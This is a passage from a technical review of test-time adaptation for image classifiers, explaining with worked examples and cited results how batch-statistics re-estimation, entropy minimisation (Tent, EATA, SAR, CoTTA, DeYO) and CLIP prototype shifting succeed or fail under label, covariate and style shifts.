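The simplest is label shift. Let the label y be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let x follow a normal distribution with mean 2y and variance 1, written N(2y, 1). The best classifier returns the sign of x and is wrong for about 2.3% of inputs. Now let class −1 rise to 7/8 of the inputs, with each class otherwise unchanged. The old classifier still has an error of 2.3%. But the overall mean has moved from 0 to

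(7/8)(−2) + (1/8)(2) = −1.5

so re-centring adds 1.5 to every input. Class −1 moves from −2 to −0.5, close to the boundary at 0, and its error rises from about 2% to about 31%. Class +1 moves to 3.5 and is almost always right, but it makes up only an eighth of the inputs, so the total error is about 27%. Rescaling the variance as well changes nothing here, because it doesn't change the sign of any value.

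Re-centring even moves the boundary in the wrong direction. With class −1 seven times as common, Bayes' rule puts the best boundary at about 0.49 on the original scale, since a borderline input now probably belongs to the common class, but re-centring puts it at −1.5, inside the common class. The household model would have this problem in a shop where nearly every photograph shows a hammer, because the method would treat part of the hammers' effect on the statistics as a change of lighting.

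The same thing happened with real images. Burns and Steinhardt tested AdaBN on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted images in ten classes, where it normally raises accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6%. They kept only some of the classes in the test data but still let the model choose among all ten. Accuracy fell as they removed classes, and was below 50% with one class left.

A second kind of failure can occur because batch normalisation uses one mean for all positions in a channel, so a change in one part of the image affects how the rest is normalised. Suppose an input has two positions. The value at the first follows N(4 + 2y, 1), and the classifier compares it with 4. The value at the second has mean 4 whatever the label. If the shift sets the second value to 0, the old classifier is unaffected because it never used that value. But the mean over both positions drops from 4 to 2. Re-estimation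 adds 2 to every value to restore the mean to 4, which moves the class −1 mean at the first position from 2 to the decision boundary at 4, so half of that class is misclassified.

To test this on images, Burns and Steinhardt blacked out a border around each image, leaving only the central 25% of its area. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the border reduced the source model's accuracy from 63.8% to 22.6%, and AdaBN reduced it further to 11.8%. On CIFAR-10, the source model's accuracy with the border was 65.0%, and AdaBN reduced it to 52.5%. The black pixels shift the channel means, and AdaBN then rescales the centre, whose scale was already correct.

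A third failure can occur when a class contains distinct groups of images and their proportions change. Suppose class −1 is an even mixture of two groups, one centred at −9 and one at −1, both with variance 1. A classifier that returns the sign of x is mostly right on both. If the first group grows to three quarters of the class, the class mean falls from −5 to −7, even though each group's own distribution is unchanged. Matching the old mean and variance within that class then moves the centre of the second group from −1 to about +1.9, on the wrong side of the boundary.

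This appears to be why AdaBN lowers accuracy even on clean test images, from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.8% to 60.3% on TinyImageNet. The training images had been randomly cropped and padded, which produced a group of values missing from the uncropped test set. Burns and Steinhardt removed most of this harm by applying the same random changes to the test images when computing statistics but not when predicting. With this fix, accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 63.8%, slightly above the source model's 63.2%. On ImageNet-C, it lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3%.

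The two-position example is formally covariate shift, because the labels, class frequencies and P(y|x) are all unchanged. The black border is nearly covariate shift too, since it sometimes hides relevant parts of an object but rarely changes the correct label. The border is also a nuisance shift, because it has nothing to do with the object. Statistics adaptation can therefore harm a model under the kind of shift that its advocates designed it for.

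### Batch size and depth

A mean from a few images is a noisy estimate, which is a further source of error even when the shift is perfectly even. Schneider and colleagues reduce the noise by mixing the training statistics with those of the test batch:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

Here μ_s is the stored mean, μ_t is the mean of the n test images, and N is the weight of the training data, expressed as a number of images. They mix the variances in the same way. For the edge-detecting channel with a stored mean of 5, a batch of 16 dim photographs with mean 2 and N = 16 gives a mixed mean of 3.5. Setting N to 0 uses only the test batch's statistics, while a very large N leaves the stored statistics almost unchanged.

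With N = 0, a ResNet-50 needed about 8 images from the same corruption to outperform the source model on ImageNet-C, and 16 to 32 images gave most of the gain. With N = 16, even a single image helped. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 for batches smaller than 32. Gains required more than 32 images on ImageNet-R and more than 64 on ObjectNet. Maharana and colleagues describe another remedy for small batches, MixNorm, which predicts statistics for each image and refines them with a moving average over earlier images.

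The statistics can come from images other than those being classified. Nado and colleagues stored the statistics of the first batch from each corruption and reused them for all later batches, with only a slight loss in performance. An image's prediction then no longer depends on the other images in its batch, which restores some of the consistency lost by re-estimating the statistics for every batch. Reusing stored statistics works as long as the conditions stay the same.

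The choice of which layers to update matters most under label shift. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which most classes share, while later ones respond to class-specific patterns, so an unusual mix of classes changes the means in later layers more. In Burns and Steinhardt's test on CIFAR-10-C, leaving the last 16 of 37 normalisation layers unchanged kept accuracy high even when only one class was present. Leaving the first layers unchanged did not have this benefit.

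Nado and colleagues tried the reverse, using test statistics only in the last normalisation layer, and the model did worse than with no adaptation. By then the earlier layers had already passed on misaligned values. Together, the two results suggest that the useful correction happens in the early layers. The household model in the hammer shop could adjust its first layers for the lighting and keep its last layers as trained.

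### Large-scale pre-training and other normalisation layers

Models with very broad training gain less from new statistics. On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues found that new statistics improved the summary error score of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network was pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its score was 51.7 and barely changed, and a larger network's score worsened from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues found that new statistics also harmed a model pre-trained on 300 million images. They suspect that its stored statistics already covered many of the corruptions, so replacing them with statistics from one small batch discarded useful information.

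Many current models have no stored averages to replace, because they use group or layer normalisation, which works within each input and so doesn't depend on batch size. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that Tent's performance on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation degraded severely with fewer than 8 images per batch, while versions with the other layers were much steadier. But these layers don't remove the effect of covariate shift. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation scored 72.4 on ImageNet-C's error measure. This was better than the batch-normalised version without adaptation, at 76.7, but much worse than that version with new statistics, at 62.2.

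Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026) point out in *Adapting Without Gradients* that the standard code for Tent and EATA looks for batch-normalisation parameters. It found none in four of the six networks in their corruption tests, which use layer normalisation, so the "adapted" models made exactly the same predictions as the source models. An average over all six networks would still have shown a gain, hiding the failure.

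Recent methods therefore align the model's internal values directly. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) store 101 percentiles of each channel, computed from 10,000 training images. At test time, they find each value's percentile within the test batch and replace the value with the training value at that percentile. This also handles nonlinear distortions, such as overexposure that compresses the bright values, provided that the distortion preserves the order of the values. For a network with one hidden layer, they prove that the percentile method undoes any such distortion exactly, while matching mean and variance works only when the distortion is a rescaling and an offset.

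In their tests with batches of 128 images, the method raised accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C from 32.6% to 36.2% for a group-normalised ResNet-50 and from 40.6% to 45.6% for a vision transformer. At the lowest severity, the ResNet-50 fell from 70.6% to 69.0%, though it gained slightly with batches of 512. For vision transformers on ImageNet, they applied the method only to the top half of the network, whereas the label-shift results on older networks would favour the opposite. They suspect that, in the lower layers, recalibrated values mix with uncorrected ones that bypass the normalisation layers. Someone with access to the training data must also compute the percentiles before the model goes into use. A batch containing only hammers would still distort the correction, because its percentiles would be as unusual as its mean.

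*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change, shifting the test images' embeddings (the vectors that the network computes for them) so that their mean is at the origin. Adapting on one batch of 64 images raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. Adapting on images from a single class also improved accuracy on the other 999, which suggests that corruption moves all classes partly in the same direction. This doesn't contradict Burns and Steinhardt, who measured accuracy on the remaining class itself.

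Correcting more than the average takes more evidence. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis estimate one rescaling and offset for a whole set of features, shared by all classes, and use it to move stored class averages to where the test images lie. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 65.1% to 68.1% for networks with layer normalisation. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, the same correction lowered accuracy by 21.2 points with batches of 64 images. Most classes were absent from every batch, so the estimate mixed the effect of the corruption with the effect of which classes were present. The final system avoided this loss because a built-in check rejected all those batches and kept the source model's predictions.

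Test features can match the training distribution perfectly and still be assigned to the wrong classes. In *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, Danda, Challa and colleagues (2026) place a small trainable network in front of a frozen classifier and adjust it until the features of the test images are distributed like those of the training images. Their counterexample has two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons, with test data that are a rotated copy of the training data. Two rotations align the distributions, but one of them swaps the classes, and comparing the distributions without labels cannot show which rotation is correct. Danda and colleagues start from a network that returns each image unchanged, and prove that a good enough starting point leads to the correct match under certain conditions. They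 justify this start by the fact that classifiers still do reasonably well on corrupted images, which is much less true of a model with 7% accuracy on Stylized ImageNet.

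## Minimising prediction entropy

Entropy minimisation makes a model's predictions more confident by updating some of its learned parameters, which statistics adaptation leaves unchanged. Maharana and colleagues describe it as the foundation of most methods for long-running adaptation. It can correct errors that remain after the means and variances are updated, but it can also make those errors worse, until the model gives nearly every input the same label.

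### Tent's objective and loop

Tent minimises the average entropy over a batch of B inputs:

L = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i)

H(p_i) is the entropy of the model's prediction for input i. If each input had its own adjustable parameters, adaptation could trivially minimise this loss by putting all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by making all inputs in a batch share the parameters that change.

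Those parameters are the scales γ and shifts β of the normalisation layers. Tent changes so few because the source model's parameters are its only trace of the training data, and large changes could lose what the model learned. In Wang and colleagues' tests, updating all the parameters never beat the source model, and updating only the last layer helped at first but then lowered accuracy. Updating more parameters did help on a harder shift, VisDA-C, where a model trained on rendered 3D objects has to recognise real ones. Tent lowered the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, and updating everything except the final classifier lowered it to 39.6%.

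For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It passes the inputs through the network, computing every layer's μ and σ from the batch.
2. It returns the predictions.
3. It computes the average entropy L and the gradient of L with respect to each γ and β.
4. It moves every γ and β one small step downhill and keeps the new values for the next batch.

Because the update comes after the prediction, a batch improves only the predictions for later batches. On ImageNet the step size was 0.00025.

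Steps 1 and 4 affect a model's features differently. Wang and colleagues found that updating the normalisation statistics moved the features of corrupted images back towards those of clean images. Tent moved them further from the clean features but closer to those of a model tuned on the correct labels. That is encouraging, but changes in entropy were only weakly related to changes in the supervised loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22 across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C.

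### Why a step strengthens the current prediction

The simplest case has two classes and one score z. The model turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the first class, so a positive z favours the first class and a negative z the second. The derivative of the entropy has two factors:

dH/dp = −log(p/(1 − p)) = −z

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

Multiplying them and reversing the sign, since the method goes downhill, gives the step for z:

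−dH/dz = z · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so the step always has the same sign as z and moves the score away from zero. The formula does not include the correct label, so the step is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

The size of the push depends on confidence. It is 0 at 50%, about 0.05 at 55%, and peaks at 0.22 at about 82%, where |z| is about 1.54. It then falls to about 0.05 at 99%. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, found the same shape with ten classes, where the push vanishes both near certainty and near a uniform guess. They consider the weak push near certainty a defect, because the most confident predictions should be the best guides. They also found that after adaptation with Tent, a model's predictions on noisy images favoured a few classes, although every class was equally common.

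*CAMA* (2026), which studies models that match images to text, proves a version of this result for many classes. An entropy-minimising step on the class scores widens the top class's lead over every other class. If every input in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the average entropy. This bound is about 90% when L is 0.1, and as L approaches 0, the model assigns the whole batch to that class with near certainty.

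In both derivations, a step on an input's own scores never changes its predicted label. Labels change because all inputs share the same parameters, so a step that lowers entropy for most of the batch also changes the scores of the rest. This can correct wrong labels or make correct ones wrong.

### Two classes and one offset

A small example shows when sharing helps. Suppose a model separates mugs from flasks with one score, positive for mugs. In daylight every mug scores +2 and every flask −2, and the two are equally common. Adaptation changes only an offset b, which is added to every score and corresponds to Tent's β. The step for b is the average of z·p(1 − p) over the inputs, so mugs push b up and flasks push it down.

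| What has happened | Mug score | Flask score | Step for b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 0.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 | −0.024 | Returns to +2 and −2 |
| All scores rise by 1.8 | +3.8 | −0.2 | +0.016 | Everything becomes "mug" |
| All scores rise by 2.5 | +4.5 | +0.5 | +0.083 | Everything becomes "mug" |
| Only flasks change | +2 | +0.5 | +0.164 | Everything becomes "mug" |
| Weak evidence, scores rise by 0.1 | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.011 | Everything becomes "mug" |

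The first row might represent a slightly dim kitchen. The model is now 82% confident on the flasks, where the push is strongest, and 92% confident on the mugs, where it is weaker. The stronger push from the flasks lowers b until both classes return to their original confidence.

With a rise of 2.5, flasks have crossed zero and the model classifies them as mugs, so both classes now push b upwards. In the row above, after a rise of 1.8, the model still classifies every object correctly, but the flasks are so close to zero that they barely push on b. The mugs push harder, so b rises until the flasks cross zero. This happens once the rise exceeds about 1.6, so adaptation can cause a model that was making no mistakes to classify flasks as mugs.

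The fourth row is more like a set of pencil drawings. The mug's handle survives as an outline, but suppose the model recognised flasks by their metallic shine, which is gone. An offset of −1.25 would put the classes at +0.75 and −0.75 and sort them perfectly, but the entropy step moves the offset in the opposite direction. Even a model that started from the right offset wouldn't stay there, as the last row shows. At +1 and −1 the classes are on the correct sides, but the push still grows with confidence. If a small disturbance moves one class outwards, that class pushes harder than the other and enlarges the disturbance. With two balanced classes, the offset is stable only if both lie beyond |z| = 1.54, which means a gap of about 3.1 or more.

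Label shift alone can also make b diverge. If mugs make up 60% of the inputs, this happens even from +2 and −2, with no change in how the objects look.

A scale c that multiplies every score behaves more simply. Its step is never negative, so c keeps growing, and the model becomes more confident in every answer without changing any of them. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) saw both effects in a full network when they ran Tent on images with heavy artificial snow. The class scores grew rapidly and came to favour one class.

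In this example, the outcome depends on whether the classes are still far apart and still on their own sides of the decision boundary with some confidence. A nuisance shift that affects all inputs alike keeps the gap, as in the first three rows, and new normalisation statistics would remove much of the common offset before entropy minimisation had any effect. A semantic shift more often weakens the evidence for some classes and not others, which closes the gap. However, heavy noise can wipe out the evidence for every class, and a change of form may leave the classes well separated. Tent's two experiments on digits fit this reading. It helped on handwriting, where the source model was already mostly right, and did harm on house numbers, where the source model was mostly wrong and many classes must already have overlapped.

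### Merged classes in medical images

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of collapse in trained networks. Their main task was to label microscope images of breast tissue from five hospitals as normal or tumour. The hospitals differ in scanners, staining and laboratory procedure. The model had trained only on images from Hospital 2, and about half of the images from each of the other hospitals show tumours.

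At Hospital 4, the unadapted model labelled 62.8% of the images normal. Entropy minimisation reduced this to 52.4%, close to the true 49.8%. At Hospital 5, the unadapted model labelled 85.0% of the images normal, and the adapted model labelled all of them normal. Since the unadapted model labelled only 15% of the Hospital 5 images "tumour", it must already have been missing at least 70% of the tumours.

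Nielen and colleagues explain this by how the classes cluster in the network's feature space. Training gives each class its own region, and the final classifier draws a boundary between the regions. The shift moves part of the tumour cluster across that boundary and into the normal one. Tent doesn't change the classifier or its boundary, and nearby features get similar updates. Entropy minimisation therefore pulls the misplaced tumour features and the normal ones closer together on the wrong side of the boundary. Each update slightly increases the skew for the next one.

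Results on natural images were similar. With moderate noise, the model did not heavily over-predict any class at the start, and it stayed stable. In heavy fog, it labelled 25.5% of images "geyser" before adaptation and 99.3% after, although geysers made up 0.2% of the images.

A severe shift could cause both the skew and the collapse, so an intervention is better evidence that one causes the other than a few before-and-after cases. Nielen and colleagues weighted each image by 1/(K·s), where K is the number of classes and s is the share of images with the same predicted class. At Hospital 5, an image labelled normal would start with a weight of 0.59 and one labelled tumour with 3.33. Tent fell to chance accuracy on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, but the weighted version never did. The correction works only if some inputs still get the rarer label, and it assumes that the classes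 are about equally common. When long runs of images came from the same class, the default weighted version scored 42.2% on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, compared with 53.0% for plain Tent.

These results suggest that class separation matters, but they do not support a simple rule based on the kind of shift. Staining and fog are nuisance shifts, and both caused collapse. The Histopantum data set contains tumours from four organs, so the tumours themselves look different, which is closer to a semantic shift. Tent raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on this data set, averaged over the two classes, from 86.6% to 88.5%. On the hospital data, its average gain was only half a percentage point.

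### Opposite labellings with equal entropy

A model that minimises entropy perfectly might still choose the wrong answer. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the symmetry of entropy in the two-class case, where H is the same for z and −z. A model that is 95% sure of "mug" therefore has the same entropy as one that is 95% sure of "flask".

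They then consider two adapted versions of a model that are both very confident on every test input but assign opposite labels to some inputs. Both have entropy near zero, so the loss can't distinguish them. Suppose there are 100 inputs and the versions disagree on 20. One may be right on 18 of those and the other on 2, a difference of 16 points in accuracy. The two versions are equally accurate only if each is right on half of the disputed inputs. With more than two classes, the symmetry between z and −z disappears, but swapping class labels still leaves the entropy unchanged.

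The proof assumes that adaptation could reach both versions. In practice, adaptation starts from the source model and changes few parameters, which rules out most relabellings. The loss can't select the correct version, so the result depends on the source model, which is a poor starting point when it is wrong about a whole class.

Shamsi and colleagues also measured how much accuracy can vary between runs that reach similar entropy. They ran DeYO, a refinement of Tent described below, five times on images with severe zoom blur, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were almost identical, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy scored 34.6%, and the best run had the second-highest entropy. All five beat the source model's 27.1%, so lowering entropy did help, but the final entropy was no guide to which runs were more accurate.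 Their remedy adapts three copies of the normalisation parameters, pushes the copies apart, and averages the predictions, which takes about three times the computation.

### Filters and resets: EATA and SAR

The earliest refinements of Tent try to learn only from trustworthy inputs. Niu and colleagues sorted images with moderate noise by entropy and ran Tent on different portions of them. The low-entropy images contributed most, and adding the most uncertain ones lowered accuracy. Their method EATA gives each input a weight:

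S(x) = e^(E₀ − H(x)) if H(x) < E₀ and cos(p(x), m) < ε; otherwise S(x) = 0

The first condition skips inputs whose entropy is above a cutoff E₀. The second compares the prediction p(x) with m, a running average of earlier predictions, and skips inputs that are too similar to it, which also saves computation. EATA then adds a penalty against forgetting:

R = Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i°)²

Here θ_i° is a parameter's original value and ω_i estimates how much the original task depends on it. Estimating ω requires a small set of in-distribution images, with the model's own predictions as labels. Press and colleagues point out that the official code uses clean ImageNet validation images, although the setting is supposed to rule out access to the training distribution.

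EATA assumes that confident predictions are mostly right, but the mug example shows that it can go wrong even when they are. After the harmless rise of 0.5, the mugs at +2.5 have an entropy of 0.27 and the flasks at −1.5 have 0.48. With a cutoff of 0.4, the filter drops the flasks, which had been pushing b back to its proper place, and the mugs then push b up unopposed. EATA's second condition would probably stop this, because the remaining predictions all resemble the running average, but it wouldn't move b back. The filter also doesn't protect against confident errors caused by a shift, which pass the cutoff and get the highest weights. On the long stream of blended corruptions that Press and colleagues built, EATA did worse with a vision transformer than no adaptation, and they tried to stabilise it by strengthening the penalty.

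SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), is motivated by how gradients behave during collapse. *Adapt in the Wild*, a later extension of the same work, plots their size, which first explodes and then drops rapidly as the model comes to predict a single class. Like EATA, SAR skips high-entropy inputs, because they tend to have large and noisy gradients. For the remaining inputs, it looks within a small distance ρ of the current parameters for the point where entropy is highest, and uses the gradient from there. This moves the model towards flat regions, where a bad update does less harm. SAR also keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the source model's parameters when the average falls below a set value, because very low entropy is a sign of collapse.

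These measures assume that collapse comes from a minority of noisy inputs. Chen and colleagues object that filtering leaves the loss unchanged. The model can still minimise entropy on the remaining inputs by giving one confident answer to everything, so it may collapse on a long or hard enough stream. Thresholds are also hard to transfer between data sets. In Nielen and colleagues' medical tests, SAR left the vision transformer's average accuracy unchanged to one decimal place on all four data sets. One possible reason is that SAR's reset threshold was set for 1,000 classes. With two classes, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so an ordinary confident model could already look collapsed and be reset.

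Chen and colleagues change the loss instead. Their method, ZeroSiam, inserts a small linear layer before the classifier and minimises the entropy of the predictions that pass through it, while penalising any difference from the predictions that skip it. The layer changes faster than the rest of the network and absorbs much of the push towards predicting a single class, while the penalty restrains the layer.

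### Averaging and restoration: CoTTA

CoTTA comes from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) and is meant for conditions that keep changing. It replaces the model's own confidence with the opinion of a second, steadier copy. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) sets out the general scheme. Both copies start as the source model. The main copy takes gradient steps to match the predictions of the second copy, the teacher, using the loss

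L = −Σ_c q_c log p_c

where q is the teacher's prediction and p the main copy's. The teacher takes no gradient steps. Its parameters are a slow running average of the main copy's, so if each step contributes 0.1%, one bad batch barely moves it.

CoTTA adds two further safeguards. The teacher averages its predictions over several altered versions of each image, and after each step CoTTA resets a few randomly chosen weights to their source values. If each weight had a 1% chance of being reset at each step, about 63% of the weights would be reset at least once within 100 steps. Kerssies and colleagues, comparing CoTTA with Tent, note that these safeguards let it update every parameter in the network.

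Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image removes errors that vary between copies. If noise makes a mug look like a kettle in one copy and a flask in another, the average may still favour "mug". Averaging does not remove an error that all the copies share. A model that classifies a pencil drawing of a mug as a flask will probably make the same error on flipped or recoloured copies, and the teacher will pass that label on as a target. Restoration has a similar limit, because it relies on the source model being good enough to return to. That is reasonable for photos taken in a dim kitchen, but less so for drawings if the model has never recognised them.

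The safeguards also weaken over time. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* repeated the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 100 times in a row. CoTTA eventually performed worse than the paper's own method, even when its teacher took only 0.01% of its weights from the student at each step. The extra computation may also cause delays that rule out real-time use, according to *CRoP* (2024), which used CoTTA as a baseline for models that interpret human-sensing data.

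### Checking for shape: DeYO

The methods above use confidence, or agreement over time, to decide which predictions to trust. In *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) examined what this confidence was based on, using Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. Its training data link each kind of bird to its usual background. In the group where the model did worst, the quarter of the pictures with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of the network's attention suggested that this was because the model relied more on the background than on the bird when it made confident mistakes. A filter like EATA's would have selected those pictures for the model to learn from.

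The proof behind DeYO extends the derivation for one score. Take a linear classifier whose score is θ·v(x), where v(x) lists the strength of each feature in the picture. An entropy step on one picture moves θ in the direction ŷ·v(x), where ŷ is the predicted class, +1 or −1. Let d be the difference between the average features of the two true classes in the test data. The step narrows the gap between the classes' average scores, and so harms the model, whenever

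ŷ · v(x) · d < 0

Suppose the two features are "shaped like a water bird" and "water in the background", and +1 means water bird. In the test pictures, water birds score 0.3 higher on shape but, because most of them stand on land, 0.5 lower on background, so d = (0.3, −0.5). A land bird on a lake has v = (0.2, 0.9), and the model confidently calls it a water bird. The dot product of v and d is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.39, so learning from this picture makes the model worse. A water bird on land with v = (0.9, 0.2) gives +0.17, so learning from it helps. Entropy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the final score and not on which feature produced it.

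DeYO tests whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops. Shuffling keeps local texture and colour but breaks up the shape. If the probability of "mug" falls from 90% to 30%, the prediction depended on shape, and DeYO learns from the image. If it falls only to 85%, the prediction depended mostly on something else, and DeYO skips the image. DeYO also skips images that fail an entropy filter, and it gives more weight to images with low entropy and a large drop. On the worst group in Waterbirds, the entropy-based methods that Lee and colleagues compared did worse than the unadapted model, while DeYO did better.

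A change of background is a nuisance shift by the definition used here, so Waterbirds is another case in which a nuisance shift makes entropy misleading, here because the model had learned to depend on the background. DeYO assumes that an object's shape still indicates its class when other features change. This is a good assumption for many drawings, which keep little besides the outline. It fails if the drawing alters the shape or the model misclassifies it. For example, a mug drawn from the side with its handle hidden has the outline of a flask, so a confident prediction of "flask" would pass DeYO's check.

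The assumption is also doubtful for objects without a characteristic outline. On Histopantum, DeYO lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 86.6% to 76.1%, perhaps because its test was designed for objects with distinct shapes and suits tissue poorly. However, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy slightly and helped both models on the hospital data. Nielen and colleagues couldn't apply DeYO to three-dimensional brain scans, because its shuffling works on two-dimensional images.

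DeYO's shape check does not rule out collapse either. Shamsi and colleagues tested a group-normalised ResNet-50 on heavy fog images, in streams with extreme class imbalance. The source model scored 33.6%, SAR scored 35.3% and DeYO scored 1.0%.

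## Image models: lighting and corruption compared with visual style

Statistics adaptation and Tent have usually gained more when lighting, background or image quality changed than when visual style changed. The test sets also differ in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of that gap comes from the kind of shift. Kerssies and colleagues appear to have been the first to compare the two directly. They ran the same methods on CORe50, the household objects filmed in different places, and on the 126-class part of DomainNet. In this report's terms, CORe50 is mostly nuisance shift and DomainNet is semantic shift.

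### Objects in new places and objects in new styles

Kerssies and colleagues applied statistics adaptation, Tent and CoTTA to ResNet-50 models. They trained each source model on one or more domains, where a domain is one setting in CORe50 or one style in DomainNet. Each method then adapted the model to the remaining domains in order, without resets and mostly in batches of 400 images. To detect forgetting, the researchers also measured accuracy on held-out source images before and after adaptation.

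Their published averages understate the change on the new domains because they include both of those source measurements, which are close to 100%. When a model moves from outdoor to indoor settings, Tent raises the published average from 58.4% to 74.8%, and raises accuracy on the eight indoor settings alone from 48.0% to 68.8%. The table leaves out the source domains.

| Source domains | New domains | Source model | New statistics | Tent | CoTTA |
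|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORe50, eight settings | Three other settings | 65.5% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| CORe50, three outdoor settings | Eight indoor settings | 48.0% | 58.4% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| CORe50, one indoor setting | Ten other settings | 38.9% | 57.5% | 62.0% | 61.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | Paintings, clip art, sketches | 54.9% | 55.1% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| DomainNet paintings | Photographs, clip art, sketches | 58.4% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 65.0% |

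Tent removed about 40% of the source model's errors on the indoor settings, but only 8% on DomainNet with photographs as the source. The two source models started at similar accuracy, so the difference isn't because one had more room to improve. New statistics alone added 10.4 points in the CORe50 test and 0.3 in the DomainNet test. When the model had trained in a single room, they added 18.6 of Tent's 23.1 points.

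A model trained in one indoor setting classified ten CORe50 objects correctly there and misclassified all ten in an outdoor setting, often with high confidence. New statistics corrected six of the errors. Tent corrected seven, because its updates fixed two more and undid one of those six corrections.

Results on DomainNet varied by style. With photographs as the source, new statistics lowered accuracy on clip art from 55.5% to 54.3%, the only case in these experiments where a method did worse than the source model on a new domain. Kerssies and colleagues thought sampling noise was an unlikely cause, given the batch size of 400, but did not identify another. Clip art may have no single style that one mean and variance can describe. Tent's gain was largest on sketches, from 46.4% to 53.2%. The order of the domains may have contributed, because the sketches came last, after Tent had adapted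 to about 48,500 paintings and pieces of clip art.

Forgetting was also worse on DomainNet than on CORe50, where no method lost more than 1.9 points on its source domain. After adapting from photographs to the other DomainNet styles, Tent had lost 2.4 points on photographs and CoTTA 4.2. When the source was paintings, Tent lost 5.4 points and CoTTA 13.4. CoTTA was more accurate than Tent on every new style, but this loss put it slightly behind Tent in the published averages. CoTTA updates all the model's parameters, and Kerssies and colleagues had also set its teacher to change quickly so that it would have an effect within a short experiment. The new styles also contained 54% more images when the source was paintings, which gave both methods longer to forget.

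### What else differed between the two data sets

Each class in CORe50 is a single object, filmed for 15 seconds (300 frames) in each setting, so the mug in the indoor test is the same mug the model was trained on outdoors. A class in DomainNet covers many objects, so a model trained on photographs of mugs is tested on different mugs as well as a different style. Some of DomainNet's difficulty would therefore remain even if every test image were a photograph.

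The domains also differ in how uniform they are. Each CORe50 setting has one background, one kind of light and one hand holding the objects, which is close to the uniform shift that new statistics can undo, while "Painting" covers many artists and techniques. When Schneider and colleagues mixed different corruptions within each batch, almost all of the gain disappeared, which shows that an uneven nuisance shift is also hard to correct. A fairer test would compare photographs with drawings of the same 50 objects by one artist, so that only the style changed.

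The breadth of the source data also matters. In CORe50, new statistics added 18.6 points when the model had trained in one setting and 7.4 when it had trained in eight. DomainNet's photographs are already varied, which alone would reduce the gain, whatever the shift. The source models also differed, as the DomainNet ones came from another research team and had an extra layer before the classifier.

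Tent's results are also harder to interpret because Kerssies and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately for each experiment and its length. They used 0.0008 for the move from outdoors to indoors, 0.0003 for the single indoor setting and 0.0001 for both DomainNet tests. Someone running a deployed model would have no labels for choosing the rate. The CORe50 test was also longer, at about 300 batches against roughly 180 on DomainNet from photographs, so Tent took more steps there, and its higher learning rate made them larger. They ran CoTTA without its averaging over altered copies of each image because the averaging had made results worse.

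When the DomainNet sequence was repeated many times, Tent soon deteriorated while CoTTA kept improving. The test didn't include lower learning rates for Tent, and it was unclear whether CoTTA's improvement would last.

The statistics adaptation result is the most trustworthy part of the comparison, because that method has no learning rate and keeps nothing from earlier batches. It also agrees with Yu and colleagues, who found that new statistics helped far more on corrupted images than on DomainNet. Because of the confounds, the difference between Tent's 20.8 points and 3.5 points is not a safe measure of how much harder style is than lighting.

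### Moving class prototypes

Much of the newer work uses CLIP, which gives a method something other than normalisation layers to adjust. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. To build a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a mug", and the text network turns it into a vector called the class prototype. The model then compares an image's vector x with each prototype t_c:

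p(c|x) = exp(cos(x, t_c)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(x, t_k)/τ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and τ is a small constant that sharpens the probabilities. For a pencil drawing, the prototype is a poor match from the start, because "a photo of a mug" doesn't describe the drawing.

Sui, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Just Shift It*, adjust the prototypes directly. Their method, TPS, adds a learned vector s_c to each one and rescales the result to length 1:

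t′_c = (t_c + s_c) / ‖t_c + s_c‖

For each test image, TPS makes 63 altered copies, mostly by cropping, and keeps the 10% of the 64 versions, including the original, with the most confident predictions. It averages their probabilities and takes one gradient step on the prototype shifts to lower the entropy of the average. It then classifies the original image with the shifted prototypes and resets the shifts to zero before the next image.

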